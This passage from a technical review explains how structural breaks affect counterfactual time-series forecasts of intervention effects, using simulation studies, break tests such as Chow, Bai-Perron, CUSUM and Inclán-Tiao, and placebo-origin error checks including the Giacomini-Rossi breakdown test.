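where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the values of the waves on that day. Tripling the coefficient noise for the last 90 days adds a further $0.072\,(z_1^2+z_2^2)$, while tripling the level noise adds 7.2. The sum $z_1^2+z_2^2$ averages 1 and cannot exceed 2.

| Process | Error s.d. on day 180, average wave values | Error s.d. on day 180, both waves at an extreme |
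|---|---|---|
| No break | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| Coefficient noise tripled | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| Level noise tripled | 3.01 | 3.01 |

Tripling the coefficient noise raises the error by about 2 per cent on average and about 4 per cent at most, whereas tripling the level noise more than doubles the error. An average of 256 absolute errors has a standard error of about 5 per cent of its value, so random variation between simulations could easily hide a 4 per cent rise. Yet Brodersen and colleagues describe a rapid loss of accuracy after the break. The caption therefore fits their results better than the sentence in the text, which is probably a mistake.

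In the version in the text, tripling the coefficient noise would double the typical error on day 180 only if the sine waves were much larger, swinging between about −17 and 17. The level typically moves by only about 2 in a year, so the two waves would then make up almost the entire series.

Even under the caption's version, the plotted percentage may not exactly double, because larger level shocks also change the size of the untreated series and therefore the effect, which is the denominator.

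### When a longer window gives a smaller error

Menchetti, Cipollini and Mealli (2021), in *Estimating the Causal Effect of an Intervention in a Time Series Setting*, found instead that their estimates became more accurate as the window lengthened. Their method, C-ARIMA, starts from an ARIMA model, which predicts a series from its past values and shocks. The analyst fits the model to the pre-intervention data and uses its forecast as the counterfactual.

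The researchers generated 1,000 daily series from January 2017 to December 2019, with an intervention on 30 June 2019 and no structural break. Each series is the sum of two covariates and a stationary remainder. The covariates include an upward trend, but the analyst observes them throughout and has to forecast only the remainder. This remainder is correlated from day to day and from week to week, and its daily shocks have a standard deviation of 5. They estimated the average effect over the first month, the first three months and all six months. The table gives their results for a constant 10 per cent effect, using the model selected by a standard statistical criterion.

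| Window | Error as a share of the true average effect | Length of 95% interval for the average effect | Coverage for single days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.418 | 42.0 | 94.25% |
| 3 months | 0.378 | 34.5 | 93.68% |
| 6 months | 0.340 | 26.3 | 93.15% |

These results do not contradict those of Brodersen and colleagues, because the two studies use different processes and estimate different quantities. In the C-ARIMA simulation, the effect of each shock fades. The parameters imply that the standard deviation of the error for a single day is 5 one day ahead and rises to a ceiling of about 19 at longer horizons. Errors several weeks apart are nearly unrelated, so they partly cancel when averaged. Once the window is much longer than the time a shock takes to fade, the standard deviation of the average error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{h}$.

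Under that rule, a window six times as long should shorten the interval by a factor of about 2.4, but the actual factor was 1.6. The first few days after the origin make up a larger share of the one-month window, and they are the easiest to forecast because recent values of the series are still informative.

| Untreated process | Error in one day's effect | Error in the average effect |
|---|---|---|
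| Level follows a random walk | Grows without limit | May fall briefly, then grows without limit |
| Series returns to a known mean or path | Grows to a ceiling | Eventually falls towards zero |

Averaging would not have reversed the pattern in the simulated advertising data, where the most precise average, according to the variance formulas, covered only two days. To rely on a long window, an analyst therefore needs evidence that the series returns to a stable path. A good fit to the earlier data may not be enough evidence, because a slowly reverting series and a random walk can look alike in a short record.

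The percentage error also depends on the size of the effect. In the one-month window, the error was 4.185 times the true effect when the effect was 1 per cent, and 0.042 times when it was 100 per cent. The forecast error was the same in both cases, about 4 per cent of the untreated series. Menchetti and colleagues also simulated an irregular effect that began at 10 per cent, climbed to 40 per cent, declined, and then rose again near the end. Its percentage error fell from 0.237 at one month to 0.138 at three, then rose to 0.173 at six because the average effect in the denominator had shrunk, even though the interval kept narrowing.

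The simulations compared C-ARIMA with a regression that assumes the effect is a constant shift and estimates it from the whole series, including the data after the intervention. This assumption reduces the error only if it is correct. The regression's error was about 0.12 in every window when the effect was a constant 10 per cent shift, but rose to between 0.42 and 0.61 when the effect was irregular. In the irregular case, its 95 per cent intervals almost never contained the true value.

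### Record length and the choice of model

Cho varied the length of the pre-intervention record from 12 to 120 months, in steps of 12, and always forecast the next 12 months. The simulated monthly series have a seasonal pattern, a smooth trend and independent noise, but no structural break. Each setting has 500 replications. In one scenario the underlying curve comes from the same family that Cho's method uses, in another growth gradually slows, and in the third the trend levels off and the annual cycle is strong.

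Cho's method is Gaussian process regression, which uses many smooth curves that fit the earlier data and widens its intervals where those curves diverge. Its intervals contained the true values at least 95 per cent of the time in all three scenarios, even with a 12-month record. Coverage was far below 95 per cent for segmented regression, which here projects a straight line plus an annual cycle. Its interval reflects the scatter around the fitted line and does not allow for the line being wrong. To an analyst who assumes a straight line, a trend that gradually flattens looks much like a drift break, even though the process has not changed.

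C-ARIMA came close to the stated coverage when Cho supplied the seasonal period, but its intervals were too narrow when the record was short. CausalImpact's coverage changed sharply with record length, falling below 95 per cent at intermediate lengths before recovering. Another year of data therefore did not always make its intervals more reliable, although every method's point estimates improved with a longer record.

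Cho averages coverage over the 12 forecast months, so these results do not show whether the last month is worse than the first. The simulated trends also follow a fixed curve. A longer record helps an analyst estimate such a curve, but when the level changes randomly, it cannot reduce the shocks that will occur after the forecast origin.

*Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis* (Waken, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reports coverage separately for each period after the intervention. The simulated data contain nine related series, each with 40 observations before the intervention and 20 after it. All nine share a random-walk level with steps of 0.30, groups of series also have their own smaller random walks, and each observation has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The data include no control series, and the background process has no break. The researchers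 ran 300 simulations in each of ten settings.

The researchers compared three methods. Their own multilevel model fits all nine series together, so the estimates for each series also use data from the others. A single-level model and CausalImpact each fit one series or group average at a time. When the intervention had no effect, the multilevel and single-level models' intervals for individual periods covered the true value 94 to 99 per cent of the time. CausalImpact's intervals covered it 85 to 94 per cent of the time, even after the researchers had matched its settings to each series.

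When there were real effects, the multilevel model's coverage for the overall and group effects rose from 93–97 per cent at the start to 96–99 per cent by the last period. When the effects were large, the single-level model's coverage for some groups fell to 88 per cent by the last period.

Both models also became more biased over time. In one setting, where a group of series had a true effect of 4.0 by the last period, the multilevel model underestimated it by 0.82 on average and the single-level model by 1.57. Both models use data from after the intervention to estimate the background as well as the effect, so the wandering level can absorb part of an effect that builds up gradually. A counterfactual forecast that ignores the target series after the forecast origin avoids this bias, but it loses any information those data contain about the background.

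Coverage was worst in the study with CausalImpact's default prior for the size of level shocks. The intervals for the average effect across all nine series contained the true value only 19 to 27 per cent of the time, and CausalImpact gave a false positive in 73 per cent of the simulations that had no effect. The level shocks in the average of the nine simulated series are roughly a third of the standard deviation of the data, whereas the default is a hundredth.

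Waken and colleagues also estimated the setting from each series' own pre-intervention data. This raised coverage to between 79 and 86 per cent and cut false detections to 20 per cent. The estimate was still at its lower limit, which equals the default, in 12 to 17 per cent of the overall series. Forty noisy observations are sometimes too few to show how much a level wanders.

The opposite mistake, applying the researchers' random-walk model to a background that returns to its mean, made the intervals too wide. In a smaller set of 50 simulations per setting, when there was no effect, the 95 per cent intervals for the post-intervention average contained the true value every time, both for individual series and overall. A random-walk model allows for uncertainty that keeps growing, while the actual uncertainty in a series that returns to its mean levels off. An analyst who cannot tell the two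 processes apart will therefore make fewer false claims by assuming a random walk, but will miss some real effects.

### A level shift before or after the forecast origin

The simulations in the C-ARIMA study, Cho, and Waken and colleagues all keep the untreated process fixed. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) instead simulate a break and vary its date. Their SynForecast software generates artificial time series and can add a break to a series without changing any earlier value, so researchers can directly compare the series with and without the break.

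The researchers generated monthly seasonal series of 144 observations and forecast the last 18. They added one lasting level shift, three times as large as the typical standard deviation of the series, at one of six positions, with five sets of 300 series for each position. The forecasts involved no intervention or control series, but a level shift affects a counterfactual forecast in the same way.

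The experiment compared three forecasting methods. Seasonal Naive repeats the values from the last 12 months. AutoETS chooses and fits an exponential smoothing model to the whole history. NHITS is a neural network, set here to use only the last 18 observations. The table shows how much the break increased each method's mean absolute scaled error. This is the average forecast error divided by the average error of a seasonal naive forecast within the earlier data. Without a break, the scaled errors were 1.012 for Seasonal Naive, 0.807 for AutoETS and 0.716 for NHITS.

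| Position of the level shift | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before the origin | +0.000 | +0.070 | +0.005 |
| 36 months before | +0.000 | +0.070 | +0.014 |
| 18 months before | +0.000 | +0.078 | +0.334 |
| 6 months before | +1.140 | +0.150 | +1.393 |
| 1 month before | +1.620 | +1.441 | +1.903 |
| 6 months after | +1.140 | +1.280 | +1.333 |

The error that a shift adds to Seasonal Naive rises in proportion to the number of forecast months at the wrong level. If the shift occurs six months before the origin, half of the 12 values the method repeats come from before the shift, so the forecast is wrong in months 1 to 6 and 13 to 18, or 12 of the 18 months. A shift six months after the origin also leaves 12 wrong months and adds the same error, 1.140. A shift one month before the origin leaves 17 wrong months, which should add about $1.140 \times 17/12 = 1.62$,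 and the simulated result matches this.

A shift 36 months before the forecast origin barely affects NHITS, because its forecast uses no values from before the shift. A shift six months before the origin increases its error much more, because the 18 observations it uses then mix two levels. The result for a shift at 18 months is too imprecise to interpret closely (standard error 0.229).

Old breaks slightly increase AutoETS's error because it fits the whole history, but it adapts far better than the other two methods to a shift six months before the origin. Its added error is then 0.150, compared with more than 1.1 for the others. With only one month of data at the new level, it does little better than they do. One high or low month could be noise, and a method that adjusted fully to every such month would forecast poorly when no shift had occurred.

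When the shift comes six months after the origin, all three methods do badly, with added errors between 1.140 and 1.333. An ordinary forecaster could soon move the origin forward and let AutoETS adjust to the new level, but the origin of a counterfactual forecast has to stay fixed.

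## Testing the pre-intervention record for breaks

Data from before the intervention contain no effect of the intervention, so an analyst can test them for breaks with ordinary statistical methods. The analyst first plots the series and its one-step forecast errors, then decides which kind of break would most harm the planned forecast and chooses a test that can detect it. If the test indicates a break, the analyst estimates its date, looks for a cause outside the data, and checks whether the result holds after allowing for autocorrelation and removing outlying days.

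### Reading the one-step errors

Breaks are usually easier to see in the one-step forecast errors than in the series itself. A wandering level produces long rises and falls even without a break, but the one-step errors are uncorrelated and have constant variance if the model is right and its parameters stay fixed. The table shows the distinct pattern that each kind of change produces in the errors of a local level model with equal level and observation noise, whose filter keeps adjusting its estimate of the level by 0.618 of each error.

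| Change in the process | One-step errors from the old filter |
|---|---|
| One day's record too high by $u$ | $u$, then $-0.62u$, $-0.24u$ and so on |
| Location shift of $b$ | $b$, then $0.38b$, $0.15b$ and so on |
| Drift break of $d$ a day | Mean settles at $1.62d$ |
| Coefficient break | Errors follow the day-to-day changes in the control |
| Level noise tripled | Variance 4.6 times as large, successive errors correlated at +0.30 |
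| Observation noise tripled | Variance 5.4 times as large, successive errors correlated at −0.25 |

A recording mistake and a location shift both first appear as a large forecast error, but the next error tends to have the opposite sign after a mistake and the same sign after a shift. If a control series barely varies, a change in its coefficient looks like a location shift.

The analyst should estimate the parameters on an early part of the record, then run the filter through the rest with those parameters fixed. If the model is fitted to the whole record, a late burst of noise can raise the estimated shock size, which partly hides the break.

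### One possible break

Suppose a new road opened on a known date, and the analyst wants to know whether traffic changed then. Gregory Chow's test of 1960 fits one regression to the whole record and separate regressions to the data before and after the date. If $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the three sums of squared residuals, $k$ is the number of coefficients and $T$ the number of observations, the statistic is

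$$F = \frac{(S_0 - S_1 - S_2)/k}{(S_1 + S_2)/(T - 2k)}.$$

The $F$ statistic is large when splitting the record improves the fit by more than chance would. For example, suppose a series is modelled as a constant mean plus independent daily noise with a standard deviation of 50. If the series averages 1,000 for 60 days and 1,025 for the next 40, $F$ is about 6.0. This exceeds the 5 per cent critical value of 3.94, so the analyst would reject stability, with a p-value of about 0.016.

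That p-value is valid only if the date was chosen without using the data. Even then, a significant result may reflect a change at some other date, as Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*.

When the break date is unknown, the analyst can compute $F$ at every candidate date and take the largest value. The candidates exclude dates too close to either end of the record, commonly the first and last 15 per cent, because the regressions on both sides of the break need enough data. Donald Andrews derived the distribution of this maximum in 1993. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021), a guide to software for these tests, treats an unknown date as the usual case.

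The largest of many statistics will often be high by chance, so it needs a higher critical value. With one coefficient and 15 per cent trimming, the large-sample 5 per cent critical value rises from 3.84 to about 8.7. An analyst who searched for the best date and still used 3.84 would find a break in about 35 per cent of stable records. The $F$ of 6.0 in the example would have a p-value of about 0.16 if the analyst had chosen day 60 by searching, which includes choosing it by looking at a plot. The correct critical value depends on the number of coefficients tested and on the trimming, as Hansen sets out.

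### Several breaks

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks. For a given number of breaks, their procedure finds the dates that minimise the total squared residuals across all segments. Dynamic programming makes the search quick by reusing the results for shorter segments.

The analyst chooses the number of breaks by testing no break against one or more, then one against two, and so on until a test fails to reject the smaller number. When each segment must cover at least 15 per cent of the record, the usual maximum is five breaks. Boldea and Hall suggest running each test at the 1 per cent level so that the whole sequence has a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent.

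This sequence can stop too early. If a series rises for three months and then returns to its old mean, no single split improves the fit much, and a test for one break may miss both changes. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, therefore recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which tests the hypothesis of no breaks against the alternative of any number up to a chosen limit. They report that its power is almost as high as that of a test that specifies the correct number of breaks.

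Analysts must also estimate when a detected break occurred. As the record lengthens, the error in the estimated date shrinks as a share of the record but not in days. Casini and Perron note that the standard confidence intervals for the date are too narrow when the break is small. Intervals proposed by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller have more accurate coverage but can span the entire record.

Some analysts choose the break dates that minimise the total misfit within segments plus a fixed penalty for each break, instead of testing for breaks. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with the PELT algorithm in *A Hybrid Deep Learning based Carbon Price Forecasting Framework with Structural Breakpoints*, using European carbon prices from 2007 to 2024. Their best forecasts had a root mean squared error 22 per cent lower than those of a model that used Bai-Perron breaks and a variance test. But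 they also changed the neural network, so the comparison does not show that PELT found better dates.

### Cumulative sums of errors and of squared errors

A small change in the mean of the one-step errors is hard to see from day to day but becomes visible when the errors accumulate. With $v_t$ for the one-step error and $s$ for its standard deviation, one version of the cumulative-sum test uses

$$S_k = \frac{1}{s\sqrt{T}}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{k} v_t - \frac{k}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t\right).$$

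The analyst rejects a constant mean at the 5 per cent level if $|S_k|$ exceeds about 1.36 at any date. The plot of $S_k$ turns sharply near the break.

This test needs a long record to detect a drift break. The drift break of 0.02 a day in the running example eventually biases the forecast badly, but it shifts the average one-step error by only a fifth of the error's standard deviation. The expected value of the test statistic reaches 1.36 only when the record has about 370 days on each side of the break.

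The corresponding test for variances accumulates squared errors. Carla Inclán and George Tiao's version, which Ren and colleagues describe, compares the share of the total that has accumulated by date $k$ with the share of time that has passed:

$$D_k = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{k} v_t^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t^2} - \frac{k}{T}, \qquad IT = \sqrt{T/2}\,\max_k |D_k|.$$

If the variance is constant, both shares grow at about the same rate. For independent normal errors, the 5 per cent critical value is again about 1.36 in large samples. To find several breaks, the analyst splits the record where $|D_k|$ is largest, repeats the test on each part until no part shows a significant break, and then retests each candidate break using only the data between the candidates on either side of it.

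The input should be one-step errors rather than visits. Estima's *INCLANTIAO.RPF*, a guide to the procedure in the RATS statistics package, restricts it to series with no serial correlation and a stationary mean. It also warns that the procedure is likely to find breaks in a series whose volatility clusters even though its parameters are fixed.

### Noisier shocks to a latent level

Observation noise makes a volatility break in the level hard to detect. In *Detection of Structural Distortions in Functional Time Series*, Datta, Sen and Ravishanker (2026) say they know of no systematic earlier work on detecting breaks within a latent process. Their state-space model allows separate break dates for the mean, the observation noise and how the latent process carries over from one period to the next. It does not allow for a break in the size of the latent shocks, but a simple formula gives the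 effect of such a break on one-step forecast errors in a local level model.

Let $g_t$ be the difference between the true level and its one-step forecast. The one-step error is $v_t = g_t + \varepsilon_t$. The filter moves its estimate by $\alpha v_t$ and the true level moves by its own shock, so

$$g_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)g_t + \eta_{\mu,t} - \alpha\varepsilon_t.$$

The three terms are independent. Once the variance of $g_t$ has settled, it must be the same on both sides of the equation, which gives

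$$\operatorname{Var}(g) = \frac{\sigma_\mu^2 + \alpha^2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{1-(1-\alpha)^2}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(v) = \operatorname{Var}(g) + \sigma_\varepsilon^2.$$

Measure everything in units of the observation-noise variance, so that $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 = 1$, and keep $\alpha$ at 0.618. Before the break $\sigma_\mu^2$ is 1, and after the level noise triples it is 9:

$$\text{before: } \frac{1+0.382}{0.854}+1 = 2.62, \qquad \text{after: } \frac{9+0.382}{0.854}+1 = 11.98.$$

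The variance of one-step errors rises by a factor of about 4.6, rather than nine, because the unchanged observation noise also contributes to the errors. The first error after the break already has 4.1 times the old variance, and the second has 4.5 times.

If the analyst suspects a break on a particular date, a variance-ratio test divides the mean squared error after that date by the mean squared error before it. With 120 errors before the date and 30 after, the one-sided 5 per cent critical value is 1.55, far below the expected ratio of about 4.6. The next table shows how detection depends on the number of days since the break. Its Inclán-Tiao column gives the statistic when both variances equal their expected values.

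| Days since the break | Critical variance ratio | Chance of detection, date known | Typical Inclán-Tiao statistic (critical value 1.36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.29 | About 75% | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1.91 | About 90% | 1.58 |
| 30 | 1.55 | Over 99% | 2.89 |

Five days are often enough to detect a break if the analyst knows which date to test, but usually not if the test must also estimate the date.

A higher variance can come from either level noise or observation noise, and the difference matters because only level shocks accumulate over the horizon. The correlation between successive errors helps to separate the two. It is about +0.30 when the level noise triples and about −0.25 when the observation noise triples. With 30 errors, the standard error of this correlation is about 0.18, so it will usually indicate the right source but will not always be conclusive.

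### Indicator saturation

Indicator saturation treats every date as a possible break. To detect location shifts, the analyst creates a step variable for each date, which takes one value up to that date and another afterwards, and uses a selection procedure to keep the significant ones. A regression cannot include as many steps as observations, so in the simplest procedure the analyst enters half of the steps, records the significant ones, does the same with the other half, and then selects again from all the steps recorded.

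*Detecting Location Shifts during Model Selection by Step-Indicator Saturation* (2015) reports simulations of step-indicator saturation with 100 observations and a 1 per cent significance level. When there was no break, the procedure kept about 1.3 per cent of the steps, or roughly one false step per record. With a more thorough search, it found a shift of four noise standard deviations at the exact date about 93 per cent of the time. For a shift of two standard deviations, the figure was between 55 and 60 per cent in most cases, but about 90 per cent if a step within three periods of the true date also counted.

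These simulated series had a fixed mean and independent noise. If a series instead follows a random walk, every daily shock shifts its level permanently, so step indicators applied directly to it would pick out ordinary large shocks as breaks.

Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma (2026), in *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression*, replace the repeated significance tests with a probability for each step. By default, each step has a prior probability of one half of being included. The prior distribution for an included step's size puts almost no weight near zero, so small fluctuations rarely count as breaks. The analyst accepts a date if its posterior probability exceeds one half. If the evidence is spread over neighbouring dates, as it may be for a gradual change, the analyst can instead accept a window of two or three periods, with default thresholds of 0.67 and 0.83 respectively. The model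 can also give outliers less weight while searching for steps.

Konrad and colleagues' main simulation had ten units observed for 30 periods, which gives 270 possible steps for only 300 observations. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, and break sizes ranged from 0.5 to 10. In the sparse design, four units had one break each. In the dense design, eight units had breaks, and four of those had two. The researchers generated 100 datasets for each combination of design and break size.

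With few breaks, the Bayesian method and the usual significance-based selection performed about equally well overall. The Bayesian method missed slightly more true breaks but made fewer false detections. With many breaks, significance-based selection became much less accurate, even for breaks larger than three standard deviations, while the Bayesian method stayed stable. In this case, more than half of its false detections were one period away from a true break for most break sizes.

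The advantage therefore matters most when an analyst expects many breaks, for example across a large set of control series. The simulated noise had constant variance, so the results do not show how the method behaves after a volatility break. Konrad and colleagues suggest a model with changing volatility could help with persistent changes, but say it would need a rather long record.

### Autocorrelation, changing variance and outliers

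The Chow example assumed independent noise. If half of each day's deviation from the mean carried over to the next day, the variance of a long average would be three times as large. Correcting for this would reduce the $F$ of 6.0 to about 2.0, and the break would no longer be significant.

The correction can hide a break, because an unmodelled shift gives neighbouring residuals the same sign, which looks like autocorrelation and inflates the estimated noise. Casini and Perron report that the power of some tests can even fall towards zero as the shift grows. They advise against Lagrange multiplier tests, which estimate the noise assuming no break, and list cumulative-sum tests among those with similar problems. Tests based on the largest $F$ are less affected, provided they allow for enough breaks.

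A change in variance can also make a test for changing coefficients reject too often. Boldea and Hall recommend taking critical values from a wild bootstrap. The analyst fits the model with no break, multiplies each residual by a random sign, adds the results back to the fitted values, and computes the largest $F$ for this new record. Repeating this 400 or 1,000 times shows how large the statistic gets when the coefficients are constant but the noise keeps its original pattern of low-variance and high-variance days. *Bootstrapping Structural Change Tests* (2018) extends this approach to the sequential tests. But random signs remove autocorrelation, and Boldea and Hall know of no proof that a bootstrap of the sequential tests is valid when the errors are autocorrelated.

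Outliers distort variance tests the most because those tests square the errors. In the test with 30 later errors, one mistaken record six standard deviations too high raises the expected ratio from 1 to about 2.7, well above the critical value of 1.55. The analyst should therefore repeat the test without the largest errors. If the result depends on one day, it is not evidence of a lasting change.

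Removing a few days is not enough when extreme values are a normal feature of the series. In *Modeling Financial Volatility in the Presence of Abrupt Changes* (2012), the Inclán-Tiao procedure found an average of 5.4 volatility regimes in simulated heavy-tailed series, almost three times the true number. In *Generalized Extreme Value Approximation to the CUMSUMQ Test for Constant Unconditional Variance* (2023), Carrion-i-Silvestre and Sansó therefore estimate how heavy the tails are before testing and adjust the critical values to match. They could not reject an infinite variance for more than a third of the 80 daily exchange rates they examined, and a test for a change in variance is meaningless if the variance is infinite.

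Long-lasting dependence in volatility also makes variance tests unreliable. In simulations in *Testing for Change in Stochastic Volatility with Long Range Dependence* (2017), the ordinary cumulative-sum test had a false-alarm rate far from the stated level, while a self-normalised version tended to reject constant variance too rarely. A rank-based test rejected it too often. Self-normalising the rank-based test kept its false-alarm rate close to the stated level but lost some power.

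Tests for breaks in several related series at once have similar requirements. The *sysbreak* (2026) software can test for breaks in both coefficients and error variances across a system of equations, but its critical values for variance breaks assume normally distributed errors.

### Breaks just before the intervention

Breaks shortly before the forecast origin, which did so much damage in the SynForecast simulations, are also the hardest to detect. If a mean shifts by $b$ on a known date, with $T_1$ observations on one side and $T_2$ on the other, and the independent noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected $t$-statistic is about

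$$\frac{b}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{T_1T_2}{T_1+T_2}}.$$

If a shift of one noise standard deviation occurs in the middle of a year of daily data, the expected test statistic is 9.6 and detection is practically certain. If it occurs with seven days left, the expected statistic is 2.6 and a 5 per cent test detects the shift about 75 per cent of the time. With one day left, the detection rate is 17 per cent.

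If the break date is unknown, 15 per cent trimming excludes the last 54 days as possible break dates. A largest-$F$ test that detects no break is therefore weak evidence that none occurred in the two months before a campaign. Some methods avoid trimming, but Casini and Perron say that they usually perform poorly in finite samples. Step-indicator saturation sets no minimum length for a regime, and Boldea and Hall suggest penalised methods for breaks near the edges of the sample. None of these methods can make up for having only a few noisy days of data after a break.

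The analyst can at least test the final weeks separately, with dates fixed in advance. If that period is too short for its own regression, another version of Chow's test checks whether its observations fit the model estimated from the earlier ones.

### Random walks that look like breaks

Tests for a constant mean assume that a series without a break has a constant mean. Suppose an analyst applies a Chow test at the midpoint of a year of daily data from the running example, which has a random-walk level and no break. The averages of the two half-years will typically differ by about 1.1, or 11 times the observation noise. If the analyst treats the daily values as independent, the test will reject stability in roughly nine out of ten such records.

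Pierre Perron showed in 1989 that standard tests can also mistake a stable series with one break for a random walk. This mistake makes forecast intervals too wide at long horizons, because the expected error keeps growing with the horizon for a random walk but levels off for a stable series.

Taking day-to-day changes removes the random walk. A drift break then becomes a shift in the mean of the changes, and the coefficients on the controls don't change. But a location shift appears only as a one-day spike, and the observation noise makes successive changes correlated, with a correlation of −0.33 in the running example. Casini and Perron describe tests for a change in trend, including one by Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu, that have nearly the same false-alarm rate whether or not the errors follow a random walk. Boldea and Hall know of no established theory for the sequential tests when there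 is a random walk.

### Repeated tests and non-rejections

An analyst who tests a target and nine independent control series at the 5 per cent level has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each at 0.5 per cent brings the overall rate back to about 5 per cent, but makes real breaks harder to find. Trying several tests, dates and transformations and reporting only one worsens this multiple-testing problem. If the analyst keeps changing the model until no test rejects, the tests become much less useful as a check on it.

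A test's failure to reject stability is weak evidence of stability if the test had little chance of detecting a harmful break. Suppose the level shocks in the running example grow by half instead of threefold 30 days before the forecast origin. The variance of one-step errors rises by a factor of 1.56, which is almost equal to the critical value, so the variance-ratio test misses the change about half the time. If the larger shocks continue and the analyst keeps the old parameters, the 95 per cent interval for day 180 covers only about 81 per cent of outcomes.

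A confidence interval for the variance ratio is more informative than the test result alone. With 120 earlier errors and 30 later ones, an observed ratio of 1.4 is not significant, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.6, so the variance of the level shocks could have more than doubled.

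## Measuring forecast error with placebo interventions

Tests for breaks can show whether a process changed in the past, but they do not measure how wrong a six-month forecast would have been. An analyst can measure this by pretending the campaign began on earlier dates and making a placebo forecast from each one. Any effect the method finds before the real campaign is forecast error.

### The procedure

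The analyst first fixes $H$, the horizon of the real study in days, and $m$, the fewest days of training data the model needs. Any date with at least $m$ days of data up to it and $H$ untreated days after it can serve as a placebo origin. At each origin, the analyst refits the model to the earlier data and forecasts all $H$ days. The refit must repeat every choice that depended on the data, such as which control series to include and how to scale the priors. Otherwise, later data leak into the forecast and make it look more accurate than it should. The forecast may still use the controls' values after the origin, as the real forecast will.

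If $o_j$ is the $j$th placebo origin and $\hat y_{j,h}$ the forecast made there for $h$ days ahead, the error is $e_{j,h} = y_{o_j+h} - \hat y_{j,h}$. With $J$ origins, the analyst tabulates for each horizon

$$\text{bias}_h = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} e_{j,h}, \qquad \text{absolute error}_h = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} |e_{j,h}|,$$

and the coverage of the stated interval. A study that will report a total or average effect needs the same table for totals or averages.

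If the analyst leaves out windows that contain a known disturbance, the results show the error in quiet times only. The analyst should therefore report the results both with and without those windows.

Placebo forecasts often train on less data than the real forecast, which can make their errors larger. If the model in the running example also has to estimate a constant drift, cutting its training data from 365 days to 180 raises the standard deviation of its error 180 days ahead from 1.64 to about 1.90.

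### Reading the error curve

The model also implies an error curve. If errors are normal, the expected absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so the running example implies 0.13 one day ahead, 0.45 at 30 days and 1.08 at 180 days. How the measured curve differs from the implied one suggests what is wrong.

| Measured errors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Too large by the same factor at every horizon | The model understates all the shocks, or they have grown |
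| About right at one day, increasingly too large later | The level or slope wanders more than the model allows, or breaks occurred inside the windows |
| Too large at one day, about right later | The model understates observation noise, or the record has outliers |
| About right at first, then flat while the implied curve rises | The series returns to a mean and the model treats it as a random walk |
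| Same sign in most windows, growing in proportion to the horizon | The estimated drift is wrong |
| About right in most windows, very large in a few | Those windows contain breaks, or the shocks have heavy tails |

An analyst who checks only one-day errors can miss a serious mistake. Suppose the analyst has the observation noise right but sets the level shocks to 0.05 a day when they are 0.1. The standard deviation of the actual errors is then 31 per cent above the implied value at one day, 89 per cent above it at 30 days and 98 per cent above it at 180 days. The 95 per cent interval covers 86 per cent of outcomes at one day and 68 per cent at 180 days.

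Errors within one long placebo window are strongly correlated, so a run of errors with the same sign is good evidence of bias only if that sign recurs across separate windows. In the running example, the errors at 90 and 180 days have the same sign about 75 per cent of the time even with no break. *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), a commentary on economic forecasts, treats a run that lasts through a whole episode as evidence that parameters have shifted, which is reasonable for one-step errors but not for errors within one long window.

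### The Giacomini-Rossi test

An analyst may also want a formal test of whether forecasts did worse than the model's fit had promised. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a "surprise loss" for each forecast. With squared error as the measure of loss, it is the squared forecast error minus the average squared residual in the data used for fitting:

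$$SL_{t+\tau} = e_{t+\tau}^2 - \overline{e^2}_{\text{fit},t}$$

Here $\tau$ is the forecast horizon. The null hypothesis is that surprise losses average zero, meaning that the model forecasts as well as it fitted. With $n$ forecasts, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{n}\;\overline{SL}}{\hat\sigma},$$

and the analyst rejects the null at the 5 per cent level if it exceeds 1.645. The test is one-sided because forecasts that do better than expected are not a breakdown. The estimate $\hat\sigma$ has to allow for correlation between successive losses. It also depends on whether the analyst fits the model once, refits it on a moving window of fixed length, or refits it on all the data so far. If the analyst fits once on $m$ observations, stable losses have their variance multiplied by $1 + n/m$, because the average loss in the fitting period is itself uncertain.

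A rejection means that the forecasts were significantly worse than the fit, but it does not identify the cause. For example, if a series has a constant mean and independent noise with a standard deviation of 50, the average squared residual is about 2,500. If the mean then shifts by 25, the expected squared forecast error rises to 3,125 and the estimated effect is biased. The expected squared error rises by the same amount if the mean stays the same and the standard deviation of the noise increases to about 56, but the estimated effect remains unbiased.

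Changes can also offset each other. If the mean shifts by 25 while the noise falls to about 43, the expected surprise loss is zero, so the test cannot detect the changes even though the forecast is biased. This is one way to understand Rossi's (2021) point in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. With enough windows, the bias column of the placebo table would still show the shift in the mean.

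Overfitting can produce a rejection even when the process has not changed. A regression with $k$ coefficients fitted to $m$ observations has an expected surprise loss of about $2k\sigma^2/m$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. With five coefficients and 50 observations, this loss is about a fifth of the noise variance. Giacomini and Rossi's test rejected too often in simulations with only 50 fitting observations. Subtracting an estimate of the overfitting term largely fixed this, except when they fitted the model only once.

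The breakdown test is useful for models with control series because a change in a predictor's own behaviour need not trigger it if the predictor's relationship to the target stays the same. Giacomini and Rossi simulated this case using the actual history of US unemployment as the predictor. A standard test for parameter breaks found instability in every simulated record because the predictor's behaviour had changed, while the breakdown test correctly indicated that the model was reliable. Of the tests they compared, only the breakdown test could detect a change in variance. It was less likely than the others to detect a single permanent shift in the mean, but with a moving window it was the best at detecting a mean that switched back and forth every 50 periods.

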